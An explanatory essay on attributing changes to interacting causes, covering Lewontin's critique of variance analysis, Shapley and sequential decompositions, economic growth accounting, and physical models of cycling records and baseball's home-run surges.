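*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), attacks a related confusion. The analysis of variance divides the variation in a trait among genes, environment and their interaction, and Lewontin shows that the result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Suppose one genotype scores higher at low temperatures and another at high temperatures, but both have the same average over the whole range. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis will find a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction, although over the whole range there is no average effect of genotype and a strong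 interaction.

The components of variance also do not predict what would happen if one cause stopped varying. Lewontin gives a case in which everyone gets the same environment and the total variation increases, because the genotypes differ more in that environment than they usually did. The philosopher Northcott has since extended the criticism, arguing that analysis of variance is unsuited to measuring how strong a cause is.

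### Leaving the interaction undivided

Lewontin also has a more basic objection, which applies even to someone who knows all the effects. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would not show who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of a single result each one produced. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued similarly in 1988 that there may be no fact about the shares of interacting causes.

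Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction instead, a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. The baseball equivalent has four entries. The home-run rate is 2 per cent with neither change, 4 per cent with the change in composition alone, 3 per cent with the change in the conversion rate alone, and 6 per cent with both. These four numbers give the rate that would have occurred under any combination of the changes, and saying that composition produced 62.5 per cent of the rise adds no information to them.

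However, the objection is stronger for a man's height than for a trend. Nobody can say how tall a man would be with no genes or no environment, but the early baseball season did exist. Composition alone adds 2 points to that season's figure, and the conversion rate alone adds 1. Only the remaining point can't be clearly assigned to either cause.

Biewen proposes reporting that remaining part separately. With three factors, his decomposition has seven terms: three effects of changing a single factor, three interactions between pairs, and one among all three. He also proves that changing the factors one after another gives the same result in every order only if every interaction is zero. In the main step of the proof, whichever factor changes first is credited with the effect of changing it alone. Any factor can come first, so if a factor's credit doesn't depend on the order, it must always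 equal that effect. The separate effects then add up to the total effect, for the full set of factors and for any subset, so every interaction is zero.

Biewen's main illustration is the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. The Theil index, which is zero when all incomes are equal, rose from 0.1005 to 0.1303. He distinguishes changes in what the labour market paid for household characteristics, changes in the tax system, and everything else. The table shows each factor's part of the rise, and the Shapley column is the average over his six orders.

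| Factor | Changed alone | Changed last | Range over all orders | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-market returns | 35% | 22% | 22–37% | 29% |
| Tax system | 25% | 14% | 13–28% | 20% |
| Everything else | 49% | 52% | 49–53% | 51% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the −12 per cent interaction between the labour market and taxes. Biewen explains that changes in the labour market moved more people to the bottom of the income distribution, where households usually pay no income tax, so the tax reforms affected fewer people than they otherwise would have. His other interactions are small and statistically insignificant. This mechanism isn't visible in the Shapley column, which lists the two factors only after about 6 points have been subtracted from each.

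Biewen calls the request for three separate shares "ill-posed". His own decomposition treats all factors alike, but it also involves a choice, because it measures everything from the early period. An analyst who starts from the later baseball season and undoes the changes finds a loss of 3 points for composition and 2 for the conversion rate, with an overlap of 1 point to subtract. The interaction becomes negative, though the four home-run rates are the same. The Shapley shares are 2.5 and 1.5 points from either starting season. The full list of interactions also becomes unwieldy, since ten factors produce 1,023 terms.

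### When a total has to be allocated

The best argument for a convention is that some totals have to be divided, whether or not there is a natural way to divide them. Suppose a baseball club has promised $1,000 for each of the 40 extra home runs per 1,000 batted balls, to be split between a coach who taught the hitters to produce more hard fly balls and a bat maker who raised the conversion rate. Telling them that $10,000 belongs to their interaction would not settle how much each should be paid. Under the Shapley rule, the coach gets $25,000 and the bat maker gets $15,000. Each gets more than the value of what they would have achieved alone and less than the club would have lost without their contribution, so neither has much reason to object.

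Audoly and colleagues defend the Shapley rule on similar grounds, as a way to divide effects in complicated economic models so that the contributions add up and do not depend on the order in which the causes are considered. In one of their examples, a variable has no effect except in combination with another, and the rule gives it half of the joint effect. That seems fair as a way to divide a payment, since the joint effect would disappear without the variable, but it is harder to defend as a description of causes. Biewen thinks that if a result needs two people and neither can achieve any of it alone, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed, though the Shapley rule would assign 50 per cent to each.

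A government would be wrong to use the Shapley share to forecast what reversing a policy would achieve. In the German data, the tax changes have a Shapley share of 20 per cent of the rise in inequality. Undoing them in 2005/2006, with everything else as it was by then, would have removed about 14 per cent of the rise, though this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of almost 11. Making them alone in 1999/2000 would have produced 25 per cent of the rise. The 20 per cent is an average of effects in different circumstances and does not correspond to any single policy decision.

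The averaging also gives weight to orders that could hardly have occurred. If reasoning training would have been useless on a model as small as GPT-2, as Epoch AI's newsletter post suggests, then a two-factor Shapley split averages that zero effect with the gain in the models that did receive the training, and credits reasoning training with only half of that gain. This might be acceptable for dividing a prize, but not for working out how much reasoning training improved those models.

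Even with a fixed rule, the choice of outcome measure can greatly change the shares attributed to each cause. Gradín and Zapata-Román (2024), in *Unpacking inequality of opportunity in Chile*, use Shapley contributions to estimate how much of the country's inequality in 2022 came from the circumstances people were born into. The estimate is 36 per cent with the Gini index, 27 to 28 per cent with three measures from the entropy family, and 17 per cent with a measure that is extremely sensitive to the poorest. They think these measures reflect different legitimate views of inequality. Their study divides differences between people rather than a trend, but dividing a trend in inequality would require the same choice of measure.

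The choice of scale causes the most trouble when growth is large. When one factor grows 100-fold and another 1,000-fold, the Shapley rule gives them 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the rise measured in levels. The split would still be close to even if the second factor had grown a million-fold, because nearly all of the rise is interaction, which the rule divides equally between the two factors. In logs, the same change lowers the first factor's share from 40 to 25 per cent. An even split in levels therefore gives almost no information about how much each factor grew.

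Reporting each share with its range over all orders would reveal such cases. For the marathon runner's fuelling, the range is only 3 percentage points wide, so the choice of rule hardly matters. For the 100-fold factor, it covers almost everything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the Shapley figure is just the middle of that range.

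## Growth accounting and the unexplained residual

Economists use growth accounting to attribute part of each year's growth in national output to capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) and part to labour. They work with growth rates one year at a time, which keeps interactions small. They call the residual total factor productivity, and many interpret it as technical progress, much as AI researchers interpret their own residual as algorithmic progress.

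### From a production function to a residual

The derivation starts with a production function, which gives the output that an economy can produce from its inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is a technology term. Over a short period, the growth rates add up:

growth of Y = growth of A + eₖ × growth of K + eₗ × growth of L

Here eₖ and eₗ are elasticities. If eₖ is 0.4, then 1 per cent more capital raises output by 0.4 per cent when labour and technology stay the same.

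National statistics contain output, capital and employment, but no elasticities. Growth accountants use shares of income in their place, for a reason that a single firm can illustrate. Suppose a firm produces output worth $1 million a year with 40 rented machines, and each machine costs $10,000 a year. In a competitive market, the firm rents more machines until another one would add only as much output as it costs, so the last machine adds about $10,000. One per cent more machines would be 0.4 of a machine, which adds $4,000, or 0.4 per cent of output. The elasticity is therefore 0.4. The firm's total rent is $400,000, which is also 40 per cent of the value of its output. The same reasoning applies to wages, so with sₖ and sₗ for the income shares of capital and labour,

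growth of A = growth of Y − sₖ × growth of K − sₗ × growth of L

The argument assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. If a firm can charge more than its costs, part of its revenue is profit from market power, and the wage share is smaller than labour's elasticity. With constant returns to scale, the two elasticities add up to 1, so the accountant can count all income that does not go to labour as capital's share. If bigger economies are more efficient, the gain from size ends up in the residual.

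The third assumption is that technology is neutral, meaning it raises the productivity of all inputs alike, so A can stand outside F as a single multiplier. If new technology helps capital more than labour, the residual for a given year still measures the gain with that year's mix of inputs, but not what the gain would have been with another mix.

CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an economics textbook, applies growth accounting to China from 1960 to 2019. Output grew by 5.9 per cent a year, capital by 8.9 per cent and employment by 1.7 per cent. With the textbook's weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, capital contributes 0.4 × 8.9 = 3.6 percentage points of annual growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.0 point. The residual is the remaining 1.3 points, or 22 per cent of the growth.

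The residual's share of growth depends on which trend the analyst wants to explain. Output per worker grew by 4.2 per cent a year and capital per worker by 7.2 per cent. Capital contributes 0.4 × 7.2 = 2.9 points to the growth in output per worker. The residual is still 1.3 points, but it is now 31 per cent of the total.

### The early estimates

The first residuals that American economists calculated were very large. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Net output per person roughly quadrupled, while hours of work per person fell slightly and capital per person tripled. With weights from the 1920s, which counted labour about three times as heavily as capital, total input per person rose by only 14 per cent, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250 per cent. With weights from the 1870s,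 input rose by 44 per cent, but productivity still rose by 175 per cent.

Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. He also gave reasons to think it was too high. The workforce contained fewer teenagers and old men than before, which probably made an average hour of work more productive. Spending on education, health and research helps raise later output, but the usual figures for capital exclude it. And if larger markets allow more specialisation, some of the rise in productivity itself resulted from the increase in inputs.

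Robert Solow made the calculation year by year in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). He used data on output per hour of work, capital per hour and capital's share of income in the American private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949. He had no good measure of idle capital, so he reduced each year's capital stock by that year's unemployment rate.

Output per hour rose from $0.623 in 1909 to $1.275 in 1949, and Solow's yearly residuals compounded to a technology term of 1.809. He divided $1.275 by 1.809 to find what output per hour would have been with the capital of 1949 and the technology of 1909, and got $0.705. More capital therefore accounted for 8 cents of the 65-cent rise, and technical change for the other 57, or 87.5 per cent. Solow used "technical change" for any shift in the production function, including shifts caused by better education.

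Solow built up the technology term from yearly growth rates but calculated the final shares from levels. He counted capital first, which assigns the whole interaction to technology. Counting technology first gives it a share of 77 per cent, and using logs gives it 83 per cent. Technical change accounts for most of the growth in all three cases, so the choice of method matters less here than the quality of the data.

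### Making the residual smaller

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* that most of the residual came from mismeasurement. They started with conventional figures for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected them in five steps.

| Correction, added to those above it | Residual, per cent a year | Share of output growth due to inputs |
|---|---|---|
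| None | 1.60 | 52.4% |
| Weights for combining goods and inputs | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| Prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| How intensively firms use capital and labour | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| Capital weighted by what it would cost to rent | 0.58 | 82.7% |
| Labour weighted by schooling | 0.10 | 96.7% |

The price correction matters because statisticians divide spending on buildings and machines by a price index to estimate how much capital firms have bought. For most structures, the official index tracked the cost of labour and materials rather than the price of the finished structure. In highway construction, the cost of inputs rose by 67 per cent between 1947 and 1959, while the price of the output rose by only 22 per cent. When the index rises too fast, statisticians underestimate the growth in capital and attribute some of the output growth it produced to productivity.

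Jorgenson and Griliches used data on electric motors in factories to estimate how heavily capital was used. Firms were running their motors for more of the time, and the two economists assumed that all other capital, inside and outside manufacturing, had followed the same trend. This adjustment lowered the residual by about 0.6 points, though a correction to labour input offset 0.15 of that. Whether the capital adjustment counts as a correction depends on how input is defined. A factory that starts a night shift gets more output from the same machines, and another analyst could credit this to better organisation rather than to more input.

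The rental correction allows for differences in how long capital lasts. A truck that wears out in five years has to earn more each year than a warehouse of the same price that lasts for fifty. If firms shift their spending towards trucks, their capital delivers more services per year even if its total purchase price doesn't change. Similarly, Jorgenson and Griliches weighted men's hours by the pay for their level of schooling. In 1939 an hour's work by a man with at least four years of college cost about four times as much as one by a man with less than five years of school.

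They thought that people acquire knowledge at a cost, as they acquire machines, and that investment in it might earn about the same return as other investment. A small residual in their accounts would therefore mean that little of the growth had come without investment, not that new knowledge was unimportant.

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution, the other main participant in the dispute, estimated the residual at 1.37 points a year for 1950 to 1962. In his 1969 reply, *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*, he pointed out that Jorgenson and Griliches's choice of 1945 as the first year made the residual as small as possible. Price controls and the return to peacetime production had distorted the figures for the first few years. Starting in 1948 raised the residual in their series from 0.10 to 0.74 per cent a year. Their residual for 1950 to 1962 was 0.30, so the choice of years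 explained only a small part of the gap between the two estimates. Denison identified the adjustment for the use of capital as the largest single reason for the rest.

Denison also disputed the weights, which are hard to observe. A shopkeeper's income, for example, is partly a wage and partly a return on the shop. Denison assigned about two-fifths of such income to capital and land, while Jorgenson and Griliches assigned almost none. But they valued output at market prices and counted everything except labour income as capital income, including sales taxes and similar charges. Denison considered this an error, and it raised capital's weight from 29 to 36 per cent. Since capital usually grows faster than labour, a larger weight for capital means a smaller residual. In the Chinese example, lowering capital's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the residual from 1.3 to 2.0 points.

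The two sides moved closer together over the next few years. *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2021) reports that Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study and credited productivity with much more of the growth, although the argument about capital continued. Some of their corrections, such as the one for construction prices, removed plain errors. The correction for schooling instead moves a real cause of growth from the residual to labour, so an analyst who wants to know how much education contributed would have to list it as a separate factor.

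### Complementary inputs and induced investment

The economist Richard Nelson compared growth to a cake. A baker can list the ingredients and find out what a little more sugar does, but Nelson thought it made no sense to divide the credit for a good cake among the flour, the sugar and the milk. Better measurement would not resolve this objection. His broader complaint was about the production function itself. In *Research on Productivity Growth and Productivity Differences*, he calls the standard model superficial, and to some degree misleading, about what makes one firm more productive than another and how new technologies arise and spread.

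Growth accounting uses each input's income share to estimate what a small increase in that input adds to output while the others stay the same. This is reasonable for a single year, but adding up forty years of estimates is harder to interpret because each year's capital share reflects that year's technology. Without the new technology, the return on additional machines would have fallen. The total therefore measures what capital contributed alongside the new technology, which may be more than the same capital would have contributed without it.

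New technology also affects how much people invest. Suppose a country's output per hour and capital per hour both double at the same steady rate over several decades, and capital always receives a third of income. Growth accounting credits capital with a third of the growth and technology with two-thirds. But if people save a constant fraction of their income, capital grows because income grows. Without technical progress, each additional machine would add less output than the one before, and capital per hour would eventually stop rising. In that sense technology causes all of the growth, including the third credited to capital.

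One way to take this into account is to credit capital only when it grows faster than output. With y for output per worker and k for capital per worker, the formula becomes

growth of y = (growth of A) / sₗ + (sₖ / sₗ) × (growth of k − growth of y)

In the doubling example, the last term is zero, so technology accounts for all the growth. In China, capital per worker grew 3 points a year faster than output per worker. Technology therefore accounts for 1.3 / 0.6 = 2.2 of the 4.2 points, and the faster growth of capital accounts for the other 2. Technology's share rises from 31 to 52 per cent, though the data are the same.

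In Hulten's description of modern growth accounting, capital and productivity interact, and both depend on other things in the economy. His earlier article, *On the "Importance" of Productivity Change* (1979), distinguished the shift in the production function from its importance for growth, which includes the additional capital it brings about. The ordinary residual measures the shift, which is how much more the same inputs could produce. Estimating what would have happened without the new technology also requires letting investment respond.

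But the second formula isn't always better. It assumes that capital would have kept pace with output whatever caused output to grow, and it attributes none of the growth to the saving this requires. Investment may also improve technology. In Kenneth Arrow's theory of learning by doing, firms become more productive as they gain experience with new equipment, so some of the residual would be an effect of investment.

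### What one history cannot identify

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved a more basic limit in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978). Even with perfect data and competitive markets, a single history of output, inputs and prices cannot identify both the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change unless the analyst restricts how technology may change. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is 0.5, and labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by 0.5 per cent. The bias of technical change is the extent to which new technology favours one input over the other.

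A common type of production function shows why. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution and let Bₖ and Bₗ be the efficiency of capital and labour, so that a doubling of Bₗ makes each hour of work count as two. If firms pay each input what it adds, then

log (capital income / labour income) = constant + ((σ − 1) / σ) × [log (K / L) + log (Bₖ / Bₗ)]

The data contain the incomes and the quantities. For any σ other than 1, the analyst can choose a path for Bₖ / Bₗ that makes the equation hold in every year. Another year of data doesn't help, because it adds one observation and one new unknown, that year's efficiency ratio.

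If a country's output and capital per hour both double, at least two explanations fit. In one, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1 and technology is neutral, so capital's share of income stays at a third however much capital or technology grows. In the other, σ is 0.5 and technology doubles the efficiency of labour. The extra capital alone would lower capital's share from a third to a fifth, and the new technology alone would raise it to a half, but if both double at the same rate, the share stays at a third. Output, wages and the return on capital are the same in both cases throughout the period.

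| | σ = 1, neutral technology | σ = 0.5, more efficient labour |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output with the new capital alone | 26% | 20% |
| Rise in output with the new technology alone | 59% | 50% |
| Rise in output with both | 100% | 100% |
| Interaction, share of the rise in levels | 15% | 30% |
| Interaction, share of the rise in logs | 0% | 15% |
| Residual, share of the growth | 67% | 67% |

Growth accounting gives a residual of 67 per cent in both cases, which correctly measures the yearly shifts along this path. But the historical data don't show what either cause would have done alone, or whether the two causes interact on the log scale. An analyst who takes logs and reports no interaction has therefore assumed that there is none.

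With an additional assumption, the analyst can estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If technology is neutral, the analyst can infer σ from changes in the income shares, and a constant share despite rapidly growing capital means that σ is 1. A weaker assumption is that the efficiencies of capital and labour each grow at a constant rate. The analyst can then estimate σ from how wages and the return on capital responded in years when capital per hour was above or below its trend. This method fails if technology also departed from its trend in those years, which is likely if firms buy more machines when better ones appear.

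Feder (2026) uses a production function of this type to divide the effect of technical change in 32 OECD countries from 1994 to 2019 into a neutral part, a part due to changes in the elasticities of output, and a part due to changes in σ. Using this type of function is not enough to justify such a division, because both columns of the table above use it. The analyst also has to restrict how the function's parameters vary over time or between countries.

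The alternative is to find cases where the price of an input changed and technology did not. Suppose a tax cut makes machines cheaper in one region, while firms in a neighbouring region have access to the same technology and pay the old price. The difference in capital per worker between the two regions gives an estimate of σ, which researchers can then use to infer the bias from the national history. The comparison works only if the tax cut doesn't lead firms in the first region to adopt different methods.

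## Physical models of sporting records

In some sports, researchers can use mechanics to derive a formula for performance and measure its inputs with wind tunnels, power meters and cameras. They can then calculate each counterfactual from the formula. Growth accountants have to assume their equivalent formula, the production function, because nobody can observe it directly.

### The cycling hour record

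The hour record is the greatest distance a cyclist has ridden on a track in one hour from a standing start. *World Hour Record* lists Ferdi Bracke's 48.093 km in Rome in 1967 and Chris Boardman's 56.375 km in Manchester in 1996, a gain of 17 per cent. Over those years riders changed their bicycles and riding positions, and may also have become stronger.

A cyclist at a steady speed on a level track has to overcome air resistance and friction. The force of air resistance grows with the square of the speed, and power is force times speed, so

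P = ½ρDv³ + Fv

P is the rider's power, v the speed, ρ the density of the air and F the friction. D is the drag area, which is the area of rider and bicycle seen from the front, multiplied by a number that is lower for more streamlined shapes. *Steady State Performance of Elite Cyclists in Record Attempts* puts air resistance at about 90 per cent of the energy a record cyclist spends. Leaving out the friction gives

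v = (2P / ρD)^(1/3)

Speed varies with the cube root of power divided by drag area, so a rider needs a third more power to go 10 per cent faster. Taking logs turns the formula into a sum:

change in log v = ⅓ × (change in log P − change in log D − change in log ρ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rider gains 20 per cent in power and loses 25 per cent of drag area, at the same air density. Speed rises by 17 per cent, and the smaller drag area accounts for 61 per cent of the gain in log speed. Friction changes this split only slightly. If friction takes up 10 per cent of the power, 1 per cent more power adds 0.36 per cent to the speed, and 1 per cent less drag area adds 0.32 per cent.

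An analyst can calculate from the distances alone that power divided by drag area rose by about 61 per cent between Bracke and Boardman, but needs a separate measurement to tell which of the two changed. Bassett, Kyle and colleagues (1999) built their model in *Comparing cycling world hour records, 1967-1996* from wind-tunnel tests, the relationship between body size and frontal area, and power readings from a device in the cranks. They used it to compare the record holders after adjusting for equipment and altitude, and its estimates agreed reasonably well with the power that elite cyclists produced. They estimated that a rider would need more than 440 watts to beat the 1996 record. Assuming sea-level air and a 10 per cent loss to friction, 440 watts implies a drag area of about 0.17 square metres.

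A later rule change allowed a rough test of the equipment's effect. Cycling's governing body banned some of the riding positions of the 1990s, and in 2000 Boardman rode again on the Manchester track with 1970s equipment, covering 49.441 km. The Open University's *Removing the technology* gives the difference between his two distances as about 10 per cent, but it is 12 per cent of the longer one. If Boardman was equally strong on both days, equipment and position account for 83 per cent of the log gain since Bracke. But he was four years older in 2000, and if his power had fallen by 10 per cent, the share would be 60 per cent. Although speed varies only with the cube root of power, a modest error in the rider's power causes a large error in the shares.

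Boardman rode only 10 metres farther in 2000 than Eddy Merckx did in 1972, but this does not show that they were equally strong, because Merckx rode in Mexico City. The air there is about a fifth thinner than at sea level, which would increase speed by 7 or 8 per cent at the same power, but it also contains less oxygen, which lowers the power. A mechanical model can predict only the gain in speed from thinner air. Estimating the loss of power requires data on how athletes perform at altitude.

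### An index for comparing sports

*The impact of technology on sporting performance in Olympic sports* (Haake, 2009) uses a performance improvement index to compare progress in events measured in different units. The index appears to compare the energy or power behind two performances. For the javelin, it matches the ratio of the distances. For the hour record, the improvement of 221 per cent matches the cube of the speed, as the power formula suggests. The record rose from 38.2 km in 1894 to 56.375 km, a factor of 1.475, and 1.475 cubed is 3.21, an increase of 221 per cent. If the figure were a plain ratio of distances, the 1890s record would have been below 18 km. The sprint figure fits the square of the speed, which is how kinetic energy varies.

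| Event | Period | Improvement index | Part linked to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m sprint | 108 years | 24% | about 4 points (clothing) |
| Pole vault | 94 years | 86% | about 30 points |
| Javelin | 76 years | 95% | about 30 points |
| Cycling, one hour | 111 years | 221% | about 100 points (aerodynamics) |

Haake also found 35 per cent over 32 years for the 4 km individual pursuit, another cycling event.

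On this scale, a rise of less than 50 per cent in distance becomes a more than threefold rise in power, and the interaction is large. Subtracting 100 points for aerodynamics leaves a rise of 121 points, so everything else multiplied the index by 2.21, and aerodynamics must have multiplied it by 1.45. Aerodynamics therefore adds 100 points if it changes last and 45 if it changes first. Its share of the rise is 45 per cent by subtraction and 32 per cent in logs. The factor of 1.45 looks sound, since the cube of the ratio between Boardman's two rides is 1.48.

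The pole vault shows that a physical model can contain an interaction that taking logarithms does not remove. In *Physics, technology and the Olympics*, Haake considers an 80 kg vaulter who runs at 10 metres a second. The run gives 4,000 joules of kinetic energy, enough to lift the vaulter's centre of mass by just over 5 metres. A bamboo pole can store about 100 joules before it breaks, and a glass-fibre pole about 2,500. If the vaulter gets half of the stored energy back, the glass-fibre pole adds 1,250 joules, and the possible height rises to about 6.5 metres.

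The extra energy comes from the vaulter's muscles, which have to bend the pole during take-off. A vaulter who keeps the old technique gains little from the new pole, and one who uses the new technique on bamboo gains about 6 cm before the pole breaks, so nearly all of the gain requires the new pole and technique together. In Haake's index, the equipment accounts for about 30 points, but in his article he credits the athletes' ability to adapt to it. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same joint effect, and the energy calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

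### The home-run surge of 2015 to 2017

The baseball example in the earlier sections used invented numbers, but it was based on a real rise in home runs. *Patterns of Home Run Hitting in the Statcast Era* (Albert, 2022) reports that Major League Baseball (MLB) players hit 4,909 home runs in 2015 and 6,105 in 2017. Fans and players attributed the rise to a livelier ball or to batters who had learned to hit upwards. In August 2017 the league's commissioner appointed ten scientists and data specialists to investigate, with the physicist Alan Nathan as chair and Albert, a statistician, among the members.

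Statcast, the league's tracking system, records the speed and angle at which each ball leaves the bat, so the committee could separate these launch conditions from carry, the distance a ball flies after a given launch. *Key takeaways from MLB study of HR rates* (2018) explains that the home-run rate had changed substantially but the share of batted balls with a suitable speed and angle for a home run had not, which suggested a change in carry, and therefore in drag.

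The committee then checked whether drag had fallen enough to explain the surge in home runs. It calculated that the drag coefficient, a measure of how strongly the air slows a ball of a given size and speed, would have to fall by about 0.012 to produce the whole surge. The measured fall was 0.0153. If both figures are exact, lower drag explains more than the whole increase, and something else held home runs back. Launch speeds did fall slightly from 2016 to 2017, but measurement error could also explain the excess.

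Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The committee fired balls at a bat-shaped surface at 120 miles an hour and found no substantial change in their bounciness. Home runs had become more common even in games played at the same temperature, and changes in pitching were too small to matter. Launch angles had risen a little, mainly among weaker home-run hitters.

Accounts of the committee's conclusion differ. The league's press release, *MLB receives report on increased home run rate*, attributes the surge to lower drag "at least in part", while *The Home Run Surge*, a summary of the committee's work, attributes it "nearly entirely" to lower drag. The data support something close to the second account. According to *What is Happening with the 2018 Home Runs?* (2018), the share of batted balls in the range of speeds and angles that produces most home runs rose from 18.0 per cent in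 2016 to 18.3 per cent in 2017. That is a relative rise of under 2 per cent, while home runs rose by 9 per cent. Still, Albert's later analysis shows that this kind of contact became steadily more common from 2015 to 2020, so batters probably made a small contribution.

### Dividing the increase of 2019

Home runs fell to 5,585 in 2018 and then jumped by 21 per cent to a record 6,776 in 2019. Four of the scientists published a second report that December. To separate launch conditions from carry, they used a statistical model of the form

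log (p / (1 − p)) = s(launch angle, launch speed)

Here p is the probability that a batted ball becomes a home run, and s is a smooth surface fitted to all the batted balls of an earlier season. The fitted model describes how that season's ball carried. Applying it to a later season's launches gives the home-run rate that the new hitting would have produced with the old ball. The difference between this rate and the earlier season's actual rate is the effect of launch conditions, and the difference between it and the later season's actual rate is the effect of carry. This is the composition-and-rate formula from the invented example, with a continuous range of launches instead of two kinds of batted ball.

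*Home Runs and Drag* (Albert and Nathan, FanGraphs, 2022) separates the effects of launch conditions and carry on a fall in baseball's home run rate. Home runs fell from 4.65 per cent of balls in play in April 2021 to 3.64 per cent in April 2022. Albert and Nathan used data from April 2018, when the ball carried about as well as in April 2021, to fit a model that predicts home runs from launch conditions. For the launches of April 2022, it predicted 4.30 per cent. Launch conditions therefore account for 0.35 percentage points of the fall, or about one third, and carry accounts for the remaining 0.66.

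This calculation changes the launch conditions first and counts the interaction as part of carry's share. If the two effects multiply, changing carry first would lower the launch share from 35 to 29 per cent, and calculating the launch share in logs gives 32 per cent. The order therefore matters little here.

Carry is a residual, so it can include effects other than drag. One is spin, which is missing from the public data that Albert and Nathan used. By Nathan's calculation, a ball hit at 103 miles an hour with a backspin of 2,000 revolutions a minute travels over 60 feet farther than one without spin. Weather also affects carry. *Home Run Hitting*, a textbook chapter by Marchi, Albert and another statistician, finds that a temperature rise of ten degrees Fahrenheit adds about 0.4 percentage points to a home-run rate of 4.65 per cent.

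Unlike the economists' residual, this one can be checked independently. Albert and Nathan estimated drag from the flight of pitched balls, corrected it for air density, and compared it month by month with the ratio of actual to predicted home runs. The points lay close to a line along which a 0.01 increase in the drag coefficient lowers the home-run rate by about 19 per cent. The flight of a pitch does not depend on how batters swing, so the match is good evidence that most of the residual is drag.

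Published estimates differ on how much lower drag and launch conditions each contributed to the increase from 2018 to 2019. At the press conference, quoted in FanGraphs' *The Home Run Committee’s Latest Report Isn’t the Final Word on Juiced Baseballs* (2019), Nathan attributed "roughly 60 percent" to lower drag and 40 per cent to launch conditions. *The Home Run Surge* gives 65 and 35 per cent. In 2020 The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed one third to launch conditions, which is a fair rounding of 35 per cent but not of 40. Rounding may explain the whole difference. The order of the changes could also produce a gap of this size, because with a 21 per cent rise, a share of 35 per cent when launch conditions change first becomes about 40 per cent when they change last. These accounts do not suggest that the committee switched the order, but the possibility is a reason not to read much into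 a 5-point difference.

The Inquirer's other claim, that seam height was the biggest single factor the scientists identified, does not fit the numbers. The seams on the 2019 balls were about a thousandth of an inch lower. *The physics of the ‘seamy’ side of baseball* (Kagan, 2020) quotes the report as saying that this difference explains only 35 per cent of the increase due to greater carry. Seam height therefore accounts for 21 to 23 per cent of the total increase, which is less than launch conditions account for. Unidentified changes in drag account for about 40 per cent.

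The 35 per cent in *The Home Run Surge* is a share of the variation in drag from ball to ball. Like a share of R-squared, it need not match the share of a change between years. Finding that second share requires multiplying the effect of seam height on drag by the change in average seam height.

### When the two factors pull in opposite directions

Home runs fell in 2018 although batters hit the ball better, because the ball did not carry as well. *What is Happening with the 2018 Home Runs?*, written during that season, found 19.4 per cent of batted balls in the home-run range, compared with 18.3 per cent the year before. That alone should have produced about 6 per cent more home runs. The season's total instead fell by 8.5 per cent, so by this rough estimate worse carry reduced home runs by about 14 per cent. On a log scale, carry accounted for 166 per cent of the fall and launch conditions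 for −66 per cent. Each effect is meaningful separately, but these percentages cannot sensibly be read as shares of the credit.

Because of the reversal, the explanation for 2019 also depends on the starting year. Measured from 2018, lower drag produced around 60 per cent of the increase in home runs. Measured from 2017, home runs rose by 11 per cent, but better launch conditions alone would have raised them by about 14 or 15 per cent, so carry would have contributed nothing or slightly reduced the total. These figures combine a partial season with rounded shares, but a separate calculation by Albert agrees with them. He used Aaron Judge's batted balls from 2022, when Judge hit 62 home runs, to predict his total with the ball of each earlier season. The prediction was between 69 and 81 with the 2019 ball, and highest with the 2017 ball. The 2019 record could therefore be credited to the ball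 if the season is compared with 2018, or to the batters if it is compared with 2017, when the previous record was set.

### Intermediate steps and causes

Drag and launch conditions are intermediate causes of home runs, and something else has to change them. The first report established that drag had fallen, but not why. It suggested that the core might sit closer to the centre of the ball, or that the ball might stay rounder as it spins, but could not confirm either idea. The second report used more precise instruments and found that seam height contributed, but most of the change in drag remained unexplained. Lloyd Smith, a member of the committee, told a reporter that they had no idea how long it would take to find the rest.

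Meredith Wills, an astrophysicist who takes baseballs apart to study them, objected that the second report gave too little detail for others to check its methods. She had found smoother leather on the 2019 balls, whereas Nathan said in *Independent study of HR surge released* (2019) that smoothness did not correlate with drag. Outside scrutiny mattered because the league owned about a quarter of Rawlings, which makes the balls. The dispute is about what changed the drag, so it mostly doesn't affect the division between launch and carry, which comes from tracking data and does not depend on any theory about leather or seams.

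Launch conditions depend on the ball as well as the batter, because a bouncier ball leaves the bat faster. Albert calls the part due to launch conditions the "player effect" and the part due to carry the "ball effect", but his player effect would include the effect of a bouncier ball. According to the Inquirer, the 2019 balls may have been slightly bouncier, but only enough to add 1.5 feet to an average fly ball. The committee found no evidence that the ball had changed launch conditions and thought a change in batters' behaviour more likely.

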